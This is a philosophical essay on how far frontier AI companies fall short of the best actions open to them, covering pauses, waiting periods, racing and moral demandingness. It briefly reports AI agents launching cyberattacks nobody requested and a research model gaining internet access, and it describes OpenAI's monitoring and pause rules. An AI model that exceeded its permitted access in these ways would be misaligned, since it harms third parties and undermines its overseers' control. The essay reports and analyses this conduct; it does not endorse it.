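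Suppose the invented company signs a contract on Monday that makes a pause unaffordable from Tuesday. Its best policy would have reached 80% with the pause, but can reach only 75% without it. If the company carries on at 72%, its gap is 3 points measured from Tuesday and 8 measured from just before it signed. Both figures are correct, and the smaller one is useful to directors deciding what to do on Tuesday, but it doesn't excuse their signing the contract. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary. After that promise, being unable to afford a pause would be a weak excuse for not pausing.

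A company can also add to its own options. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than competitors. But Soares is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. If a company can't slow down safely because no one can check whether its rivals have slowed down too, it could help develop a way to check, or lobby for a law that would require the checks. Both are among its options, though a list that treats today's race as fixed would omit them.

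### What the company would carry through

An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own choices would stop him. If he declines, the editor will find someone else, who will write a worse review. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) whether he should accept.

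PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the general form of such cases. A person can do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well would be best, not doing it second best and doing it badly worst, but the person would in fact do it badly. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but would choose to get drunk there and ruin it.

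Actualists think that what you would freely do later affects what you ought to do now, so Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think it doesn't, so he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course he can follow. Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they also held that the whole course he ought to follow is to accept and write the review. Their view has the odd result that he ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept.

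Both positions have a problem. If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice and accepts, the book gets no review, which everyone agrees is the worst result. The actualist's advice avoids that, but it implies that the less reliable people are, the fewer duties they have. A conscientious colleague would have to accept and write the review, while Procrastinate has no such duty because he is lazy.

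The case applies to a company with a few changes. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the company announces a pause and keeps to it, 72% if it carries on as before, and 69% if it announces a pause and abandons it as soon as a rival releases a better model, because nobody will then believe its next announcement. If the company is sure to abandon the pause, an actualist will tell it to carry on. If it does carry on, its gap is zero when the option set contains only what it would in fact carry through, but a possibilist will say the gap is 8 percentage points.

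In practice people can only give odds on what a company will do. *Probabilism* develops a third position in the philosophical debate for those who think that freedom requires an open future. For the company, if q is the probability that it keeps to the pause:

**V(announcing a pause)** = 80q + 69(1 − q) = 69 + 11q

This is above 72 whenever q is more than 3/11, or about 27%. So a company that says it would probably give in to commercial pressure hasn't yet shown that it should not start.

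The philosopher Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view that uses two kinds of "ought". The practical one takes a person's failings into account, and may require them to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later, though the act is still wrong. On this view, a company may consider its own predictable weakness when deciding what to do next, but may not use it as a defense against critics. If the company says it didn't announce a pause because it would have broken it, critics can reply that it had no good reason to break it.

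This seems right for companies, partly because they have remedies that Procrastinate lacks. Securitism, a view associated with the philosopher Douglas Portmore, limits a person's options to what they can make sure of doing by what they intend now. Procrastinate may be unable to form a resolution now that would still hold next month. A company's directors can't directly control their successors, who might abandon the pause, any more than they can control a rival. But they can give an outside body the power to decide when training restarts, or sign contracts that don't depend on the next model arriving on time. If they could have bound their successors and chose not to, the expected failure is partly their own doing.

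Outsiders can rely on the prediction without this difficulty. An editor who knows that Procrastinate puts things off should ask someone else, and a government that expects companies to abandon voluntary pauses has a reason to pass a law.

### What the company could know

Jackson described another case in the 1991 paper *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*. A doctor, Jill, has to treat a patient, John, for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition but not cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

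She should prescribe drug A. If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, then A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have 50. Yet Jill knows that A won't have the best outcome, because either B or C would do better. So the right choice can be one that the chooser knows will have only the second-best outcome. If John later learns that B was the cure, he can't fairly complain that Jill fell 10 points short, because no drug had a higher expected value on the evidence she had.

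Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the doctor could have found out which drug was fatal. Suppose a laboratory test could identify it but would take 2 points off the outcome. Testing and then prescribing the cure would be worth 98, so prescribing A without testing would fall 8 points short. The test belongs in her option set as long as it takes off less than the 10 points it can gain. Similarly, a company that releases a model without running a test it could afford can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know what the model would do.

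Amodei describes Anthropic's course as a middle way between not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly fast. If this middle way is like drug A, it could be the best choice even if everyone knew that one of the extremes would turn out better, but not which one. The invented figures below show the chance of a good outcome when a company doesn't know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

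| Policy | If safety is easy | If safety is hard | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Slow down | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Stop alone | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Slowing down is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which world they are in, even though it is not the best policy in either world. That depends on the 50% in the middle row. If slowing down gave only a 30% chance when safety is hard, its expected value would be 60%, and stopping would be better. Drug A is a good choice because it works tolerably well whichever of the other drugs is fatal. A company that takes a middle course has to show that its course would also work tolerably well in either world.

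The best available action also depends on the date. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the autumn of 2026 he thought that current models were an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company that races now is making a mistake that it didn't make by carrying on in 2023. But three more years would also have helped governments write laws and work out how to verify an international agreement, and that was foreseeable in 2023.

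### What Anthropic says it can do alone

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident is named after one of the victims, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

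His September essay sorts the remedies by who has to agree to them. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. They check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress require other companies in democratic countries to take part, with help from their governments. The last step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, and he says explicitly that it doesn't mean halting training.

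Anthropic had made a similar distinction in June. Quartz (2026) reported the company's argument that a pause by one developer alone would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that was needed. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found much the same opinion across the industry in July, that a slowdown might soon be necessary but no company could risk slowing down alone.

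In the second part of his essay, at the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim means that a pause isn't an available option, while the second means that it isn't the best option, even if it is available. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This implies that Anthropic is able to stop, so he must think it infeasible to stop everyone. His case against Anthropic pausing alone therefore rests on the consequences, which critics can dispute without knowing about the company's finances.

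By then Anthropic had gone further on its own. It had agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and it had delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Its reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), gives median delays to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

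| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model underestimates this slightly. The delay was longer than the 14-day wait but not necessarily a bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime and the delayed run could presumably start with better methods. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic gains weeks by acting alone, while Amodei thinks that the company and its rivals could make good use of a year or two.

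Whether the difference counts towards Anthropic's gap depends on who could provide the extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. In this view, the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Only a government could do most of this. Anthropic can't negotiate with China, so its option is to argue for the plan in public, and the value of doing so has to be discounted by the chance that nobody listens.

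Anthropic also has an interest in which actions people believe it can't take. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks why the industry should police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the September essay. This is weak evidence that coordination among rivals is feasible, since praising a plan commits them to nothing. But it makes it harder for any of the three to claim that the others would never discuss it.

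### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that opponents of a unilateral pause usually attack its worst version. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, was answering Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, who opposes telling companies to stop whatever their rivals do. The pause that Irving defends works like this:

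1. One frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. It stops all its frontier training runs or, in a stricter version, small-scale research on capabilities as well.
2. The company defines the pause in its own terms, using the teams and projects it already has. It offers to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition, so that it gradually becomes compatible with what they do.
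3. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and to products, and doesn't simply dismiss them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Irving thinks letting the company write its own definition makes the pause much easier than a coordinated one, because the pause disrupts other work less and nobody has to agree on terms first. The company would also keep some of its income, since staff would still be working on products.

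Irving disagrees with the common assumption that it would be easier to get each company to promise to pause if the others do. He argues that such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies tend not to do. His own plan has some of the same problem, since someone has to judge whether the rivals have followed. But under his plan the company has already paused, so if the evidence is unclear it needs a reason to resume training, whereas under a conditional promise it would keep training.

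The resumption clause limits the damage if the plan fails. Suppose a pause raises the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points if rivals follow. If they don't, a pause that ends after a few months lowers that chance by 1 point, and one that continues regardless lowers it by 5. If r is the probability that rivals follow, the limited pause is worth making when 8r > 1 − r, so r must be above about 11%. For the unlimited pause, r must be above about 38%.

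But rivals can also read the clause, and they may decide to wait until the pause ends. Suppose they would follow an unlimited pause 40% of the time but a limited one only 10% of the time. The unlimited pause is then worth 3.2 − 3.0, or +0.2 points, and the limited one 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1. With the other figures unchanged, Irving's limited pause is better than the unlimited one if the chance that rivals follow it is above about 13%, a third of the chance that they follow an unlimited one. Even at 10%, the limited pause would do less harm than the unlimited one if a failed unlimited pause lost more than 5.5 points instead of 5, but both would then do more harm than good.

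Amodei gives some reason to expect rivals to respond to a pause. He recalls that when new recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he told them to explain this to the companies they had turned down, and he says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He considers such effects very strong. If he is right, it is odd to assume that a pause would have no effect except to let someone else take the lead. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, similarly objects that the company's June 2026 argument leaves out many of the effects a pause could have. Anthropic's best answer is that rivals copy practices that help them recruit without giving up much, and a pause would require them to give up a lot.

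Events in 2026 tested whether a company can stop at all. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest frontier run on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring OpenAI introduced adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it wouldn't pass this on to customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, under a new rule, staff must immediately pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from that monitoring is a false alarm.

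OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explained that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but about two weeks later *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some training too.

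OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work at short notice, without a law or a promise from its rivals, which makes the first step of Irving's plan look feasible. But the September pause lasted only eleven days, and Irving's would have to last long enough for other companies to decide whether to join. OpenAI was also responding to an incident, so managers had a specific fault to repair and an obvious point at which to resume. A pause meant to persuade rivals has no such end point, and it gives customers more time to leave. OpenAI's pauses are also poor evidence about whether rivals would follow.

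What a pause stops matters as much as how long it lasts. Anthropic would be free to define the pause, and if it stopped only its large training runs, Lifland's estimate suggests that even six weeks might delay dangerous capabilities by just a few days. Also stopping small-scale capability research would be more disruptive but would probably gain much more time.

### Racing now and slowing down later

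In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a person writing as CA23 (2026) says that Anthropic's behaviour suggests it already plans to pause, but only after racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. During the pause, Anthropic would use up its lead doing alignment research. It would then let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a pivotal act, a single step that would permanently change the world's strategic situation, for example by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has not published a plan in these terms.

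CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but first offers six points in its favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans for it that anyone has laid out in full. The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic's gathering power for itself. Its models show less ordinary misbehaviour than OpenAI's. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

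Only some of these points bear on whether Anthropic is doing the best it can. Its better-behaved models show that it ranks above OpenAI, and its influence on competitors' practices counts towards its net impact, but neither shows that it is taking the best action available. Commercial success does affect which actions are available, since a company with money and access to policymakers in Washington can do things that a small nonprofit can't. But that is also a reason to expect more of Anthropic. The point about fully developed plans is a good one against critics who have none, though it is weaker now that Irving and Lifland have described alternatives.

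One of CA23's main objections is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for a final pause. Defenders of a company often complain that critics compare it with an ideal. CA23 makes the same complaint about Anthropic's own plan, which relies on a long final pause that may not be available. If the lead is three weeks, an estimate of the value of racing should count three weeks of alignment research at the end, not the year or two Amodei hopes for.

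The plan also resembles Professor Procrastinate's choice, since racing to the front is like accepting the invitation and spending the lead on safety is like writing the review. If Anthropic would race and then fail to slow down, an actualist should tell it not to race. A company therefore weakens its case for racing if it says it can't trust itself to hold a pause today, because its plan may depend on holding one later, when the models are worth far more and competition is stronger.

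Mikhail Samin, another critic of Anthropic, shares this doubt and asks whether anyone expects the company to give up its place at the frontier if that were the only way to spend more than a quarter of its computing power on safety. If Anthropic now avoids steps that would slow everyone down, Samin sees little reason to think it will behave responsibly when the pressure not to is greatest. Present conduct is reasonable evidence about future conduct, but that evidence also includes the August and September pauses and Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

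Samin also thinks that using AI to do the safety research can't work, because a superhuman system would kill people instead of doing the research and a weaker one couldn't solve the problem. This argument leaves out systems that are better than people at some kinds of research but still controllable. The strategy CA23 describes would use such systems, though it is uncertain whether they can do enough in the time available.

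Samin thinks Anthropic does some great research, but that its main contribution as a frontier company could have been working to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, that laws stop the race to the bottom, that governments understand the problem, and that the public knows what is happening and what proposed laws would do. Samin accuses it of arguing against regulation in private instead. No company can ensure most of these outcomes, but it can publish evidence of danger, testify, and back a strict bill in public and in private. The gap between what a company does and the best action open to it should reflect how much those efforts could be expected to achieve.

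CA23 likewise ends with advice for Anthropic and, separately, for its employees on how to improve the company's expected impact.

### Whether an option is real

Companies can fairly object that critics invent ideal options. Saying that a company should have stopped the race is easy, but it leaves out the difficulties of doing so. Supporters of pacing have the same problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that slowing down when institutions can't keep up is a better idea than halting and later resuming from a worse position, but that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Defending any one of the flawed mechanisms is much harder than saying that one would like to pace the frontier.

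We can judge whether an action is available by asking what steps it involves, what the developer would have to give up to take them, and whether anyone has done something similar. Some of the proposals above do better on this test than others.

| Proposal | First step | Who else must agree | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Give outsiders nearly the access of employees | The evaluators | Supervisors who work inside banks |
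| Waiting period (Amodei) | Keep each new model out of capability research for a set time | Nobody for one company, government for all | Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
| Conditional pause (Irving) | Announce a halt to frontier training | Nobody at first, rivals if it is to last | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 |
| Pause, then negotiate (Lifland) | Halt AI research nationally | The US government, then China | None for AI on this scale |

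Samin's proposal isn't in the table because it describes results. It could be added if someone named the bill, the testimony or the evidence that Anthropic should have published.

Precedent is useful evidence that an action was available, but critics shouldn't always have to produce one. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, no frontier developer had issued anything quite like it, so a strict demand for precedent would have excluded the policy from the company's options. Testing steps one at a time can also mislead. In the first section's example, slowing down and campaigning for a law each did harm alone but did a great deal of good together, so critics should be able to propose steps as a package and have them judged together.

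The charge of hindsight is easier to answer, because a critic can give the date of the decision and rely only on what the company knew then or could reasonably have found out. The
criticism is stronger if someone recommended the option at the time. Irving's plan dates from November 2026, so it is a fair standard for what Anthropic does in 2027, but it would be unfair to blame the company for not following its details in 2024.

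Companies also complain that critics keep raising the standard. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and announced a waiting period in November, and the next day Lifland called its position a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. Sometimes the standard should rise, because a company can achieve more by speaking out or slowing down as rivals, governments and the public become more worried. Conduct that was nearly the best available in 2024 may fall far short of the best available in 2026.

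Some critics instead judge a company by whether its efforts are sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". But the moment may require more than any company can do. If only ten years of worldwide slowdown would make AI safe, Anthropic's efforts are insufficient whatever it does, and the shortfall doesn't show how well it uses its options. A critic who wants to blame the company has to show that it could have achieved some of the missing safety.

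Once a critic has named the steps, the company should say which of them wouldn't work and why, because it knows its contracts, cash and investors' terms, and outsiders mostly don't. If Anthropic replied to Irving that a three-month pause would breach a particular contract, people could ask what the breach would cost and whether the other party would agree to a delay. If it replied only that no company can afford to pause alone, they would have nothing to check.

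## How much morality may demand of a company that takes part

Suppose everyone agrees that the invented company could reach an 80% chance of a good outcome and that its actual policy gives 72%. Its directors could still deny doing anything wrong, arguing that closing the gap would require too great a sacrifice and that nobody has to do everything they can for the world. Norcross, who thinks acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, would say there is nothing to discuss beyond the 8-point difference. Most people also want to know whether the company has a duty to close the gap.

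### Singer's pond

The best-known argument that people must do far more good than they do comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer imagines someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The walker clearly ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He thought it made no difference whether the child was nearby or in Bengal, where millions of refugees were then short of food, or whether other people could also help and didn't. Strictly applied, the principle requires well-off people to keep giving until giving more would hurt them and their families as much as it helped anyone else.

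The demand on a frontier developer is even greater. If a bad outcome meant the death of all 8 billion people, a gap of 8 percentage points in its probability would mean 640 million expected deaths. Hardly any commercial loss compares to that, so the company would have to accept bankruptcy if the best policy led to it.

The demandingness objection is that a moral view is mistaken if it requires too great a sacrifice. *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (Sobel, 2007) discusses Tim Mulgan's example of Affluent, who has already given a lot to charity and then buys expensive theatre tickets instead of giving that money too. Consequentialism implies that the purchase is wrong, and objectors think this is unreasonable.

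In *Care and demandingness*, Carlsmith doubts that there is a limit on how much morality can demand, because we don't expect such a limit elsewhere. The length of a detour, for example, is no evidence that the bridge it avoids is safe. Carlsmith thinks that the more we see morality as continuous with caring about things in general, the less sense it makes to expect a guarantee that it won't be too demanding. People who went into AI because they cared how it turned out are in a poor position to disagree, since whether slowing down would lower the risk doesn't depend on how much they would have to give up.

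### Asking for less than the best

Samuel Scheffler tried to make room for people's own lives in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He gave each person a prerogative to count their own interests more heavily than other people's, multiplying them by some number M. A person may decline the best act if:

**M × the cost of the best act to that person ≥ the loss to everyone else if that person declines**

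A company has no life of its own to protect, but its staff and investors do, and they would bear the losses from a pause. Suppose, very generously, that those losses are together as bad as 1,000 deaths and that M is 100. They would then count as much as 100,000 deaths, so the prerogative would excuse a gap of about 0.001 percentage points in a risk to 8 billion people. That is far smaller than the invented company's gap of 8 points. The prerogative would excuse much more if the danger were ordinary chatbot errors.

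Scheffler also meant the prerogative for projects that compete with the general good, such as writing novels or raising a family. But McCandlish said that Anthropic exists only to make AI go well. Anyone who gives that project extra weight has more reason to close the gap.

Shelly Kagan also objected that if people may give their own interests a hundred times the weight of other people's, they may let a stranger die to keep their savings, but they may also kill a rich uncle to inherit his money. Scheffler replied, though Sobel thinks he couldn't rebut the general criticism. Ordinary morality gives people some freedom not to help but almost none to do serious harm for gain, and a company that exposes the public to danger for commercial reasons needs the second kind of freedom.

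Satisficing is a simpler way to make morality less demanding. It permits any act whose results are good enough, even if better results were possible. The invented company passes with a threshold of 70% and fails with one of 75%, so the verdict depends on a number that the theory doesn't specify.

Mowshowitz thinks that people's opinions of Anthropic depend partly on what they think AI safety requires. Anthropic looks great to someone who believes that safety mainly needs excellent operations and people who care about the future. If the problems go well beyond that, things look grim for everyone. Whether a company's conduct is good enough can therefore depend on how hard safety turns out to be, which no company controls. A threshold for conduct, such as devoting a certain share of computing power to safety, would avoid this, but someone would still have to defend the number.

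Satisficing also excuses a company for not doing better when doing better would require no sacrifice. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the company could go from 72% to 73% by turning on a safeguard that it has already built and that costs nothing to run. A satisficer can't fault the company for leaving the safeguard off. Avoiding excessive moral demands doesn't require this result, since the company would sacrifice nothing by turning the safeguard on.

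In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy objected that Singer's principle is unfair because it requires people who have done their share to also do what others fail to do. He proposed that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. If ten people could each save one of ten drowning children and nine walk away, on his view the tenth has to save only one. That is hard to accept when a second child is within easy reach, but more attractive for large, permanent burdens such as world poverty.

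A company with reckless rivals might claim this protection. Suppose a joint pause would cost each of five companies $5 billion, while a pause by one alone would cost it $20 billion because its customers would leave. Four of them refuse to pause. Under Murphy's principle, the fifth may refuse too, but it still owes a sacrifice of up to $5 billion and should make it in whatever way now does the most good. It might pay for outside checks, accept a shorter delay, or campaign for a law that binds all five.

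Murphy designed the principle for duties to help people, but a frontier developer creates some of the danger itself. A sober driver on a road full of drunk ones didn't make them drink, but must still drive safely, and may have to go slower than usual because a mistake is more dangerous there. Similarly, a rushed release can do more damage when rivals are likely to respond by rushing their own. Murphy's principle can limit how much a careful company must spend on cleaning up after the others, but not how much care it must take with its own models.

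One can argue against stopping alone without appealing to fairness or sacrifice. Alexander opposes telling companies to stop alone. He thinks people should work for a global pause, but he also wants a backup plan in which companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as possible, then spend their lead on alignment research at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. If he is right, stopping alone isn't the best policy, so a company can reject it without needing permission to do less than the best.

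But Alexander's plan is also very demanding. It works only if the companies actually give up their lead, at a time when staying ahead for a few months may be worth more than everything they have earned.

### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sobel thinks the demandingness objection can't be a fundamental reason to reject consequentialism. In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney, and objectors say this is too much to ask.

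Sally could complain too, because under a moral view that lets Joe refuse, she will lose her life, which is a greater loss than a kidney. If only the size of the loss mattered, her complaint would be stronger than his. Objectors must therefore already believe that the losses a moral view requires people to accept matter more than the losses it allows people to suffer when no one helps them. Anyone who believes that has already rejected consequentialism, and the objection gives them no reason for doing so. Sobel concludes that if we should reject consequentialism, it must be for reasons independent of the objection.

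Someone might answer that consequentialism is too demanding over a whole life. Other moral views also require great sacrifices at times. For example, they forbid Sally to kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will otherwise die. But consequentialism requires these sacrifices and many more. Sobel replies that adding up losses over a lifetime doesn't help, because the total still includes what givers lose and leaves out what people lose when nobody helps them. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, a later chapter, he stands by the earlier argument and insists that objectors must explain which losses count as especially demanding.

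This doesn't prove that Joe must give up his kidney. He may be entitled to refuse for a separate reason, perhaps that his body belongs to him. A company would need its own reason. It owns its computers and money, but owning something doesn't usually entitle people to endanger others with it.

The company's position also differs from Joe's. Sally is already ill and wants his help, while people who fear a company's models mostly want the company not to endanger them. A company that says it can't survive commercially without risking other people's lives is closer to Sally planning the kidnapping. Her need is greater than any company's, but it doesn't entitle her to Joe's kidney.

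Suppose that 3 of the 8 points in the invented company's gap come from avoidable risks that its own models create, and the other 5 come from help it could give but doesn't, such as paying for outside safety research or campaigning for a treaty. The demandingness objection, whatever its force, applies mainly to the 5. The two parts are difficult to separate when a company makes the world more dangerous by provoking its rivals, since the rivals also choose how to respond. Still, a company that could foresee their response can't treat preventing the resulting danger as purely a matter of charity.

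### Saving one child when you could save two

Even people who accept the demandingness objection may think that a company has to do better once it takes part. The philosopher Joe Horton described a puzzle of this kind in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out the difficulty in three claims:

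1. You may save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great.
2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice.
3. You ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The first two claims seem right, and together they seem to imply the third. But the third would discourage someone who is willing to save one child from doing so, and then both would die. Parfit (1996) used a similar case, in which someone bears a great cost to save one of a stranger's arms. This is admirable if the only alternative is to do nothing, but not if the same cost would save both arms.

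Horton's own solution is that what you ought to do depends on whether you are willing to lose your arms. If you aren't, you are permitted to save neither child. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you can't use the loss to justify leaving the other, so you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you ought at least to save one.

Pummer finds two difficulties in Horton's view. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so the view implies that they were obliged to, and that nobody goes beyond their duty by making such a sacrifice. Second, the view seems to imply that selfish people have less demanding duties. Two people might both keep their arms while the children die, though one was willing either to make the sacrifice or not to, and the other would never have considered it. Horton's view implies that only the first did wrong.

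Pummer instead rejects the step from the first two claims to the third. That step assumes that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one. This is often good advice. For example, someone who isn't going to say anything nice ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. But Pummer gives a case in which it fails. Pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also a different child's foot. Whichever button you press, you die in agony.

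You may refuse to press either button. Pressing the first is wrong, because you could have saved the foot as well without giving up anything more. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that they must therefore let a hundred children die. Pressing the first is wrong only in comparison with pressing the second, and it is still far better than doing nothing.

Pummer thinks you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. He adds that if you save at least one, you ought to save both. This last duty is a conditional obligation, so it applies only to someone who chooses to do something optional. It doesn't imply that you had to sacrifice your arms.

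The view also applies when there are more options. Refusing to do the best doesn't leave you free to choose anything that is better than doing nothing. If you could save one, two or three children with the same sacrifice and won't save all three, you ought to save two or none.

In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) apply similar reasoning to charity, arguing that people who are going to give ought to choose the charity that would do the most good with the gift. They base this on their principle of Costless Good, which says it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one good when the same sacrifice would have achieved a greater one. They acknowledge that this principle is controversial and offer a less controversial one about giving aid.

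### A company that could have stayed out

Nobody had to found a frontier AI company, but the parallel with the two children suggests that those who did may owe it to the public to choose the better of two policies that cost them the same. The figures below are again invented.

| Course | Cost to the founders | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never start a company | None | 70% |
| Build AI and keep safety methods secret | $10 billion | 72% |
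| Build AI and publish safety methods | $10 billion | 74% |
| Build AI, publish safety methods and slow down | $15 billion | 80% |

Keeping the methods secret is wrong here, because publishing them requires no greater sacrifice and adds 2 points. The company can't defend itself by saying that 72% is better than 70%, just as pointing to the first child doesn't answer a complaint about the second. The LessWrong commenter who was disappointed in a net-positive company made this kind of complaint.

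Net impact still matters if the company isn't going to publish. On Pummer's view, it may then build AI in secret, because that is better than never starting. But if the figure for never starting were 75%, building in secret would make the future worse, so it would no longer be like saving one child, and the founders ought to have stayed out.

Some real choices cost a company almost the same. A lobbyist's time costs as much whether the lobbyist supports a strict bill or a weak one, and two experiments may need the same computers. But the options are rarely exactly equal, because a strict law would bind the company that lobbied for it, and published methods may help competitors.

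Slowing down, the last row of the table, costs $5 billion more than publishing alone, so Costless Good doesn't apply to it. The same is true of much of what critics want from companies. We can adapt the children's case so that you also lose a toe if you save the second child. You lose your arms whichever child you save, so you have to weigh only the toe against the second child's life. Likewise, a company that is going to build AI and publish its methods has to ask whether $5 billion is too much to pay for 6 more points, and it can't refuse by citing the whole $15 billion. If the danger is extinction, those 6 points are 480 million lives in expectation.

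A company might answer that it has already given enough, as Affluent had before buying the tickets. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, delaying its training run, and admitting embedded evaluators. Past sacrifices could reasonably limit how much more anyone must do to help others, but they don't give a company permission to endanger people, just as donating generously doesn't give someone permission to drive drunk.

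It is also unclear whether founders sacrifice anything. In Horton's case, the person is permitted to save neither child because saving them would mean losing both arms. Someone who starts a successful AI company, however, may become a billionaire. A safer policy would then usually only reduce the founders' gain, leaving them richer than if they had stayed out. That makes it much harder to excuse a shortfall by appealing to sacrifice.

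The parallel fails more seriously because founding a frontier developer, unlike rescuing the children, doesn't leave everyone else unharmed. Suppose you could reach the children by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. You may stay on shore, but if you go, you have to steer round the swimmers. This duty is also conditional, but it holds even if the safer route takes more time and fuel. Similarly, nobody has to become a surgeon, but a surgeon must sterilise the instruments even if that is expensive.

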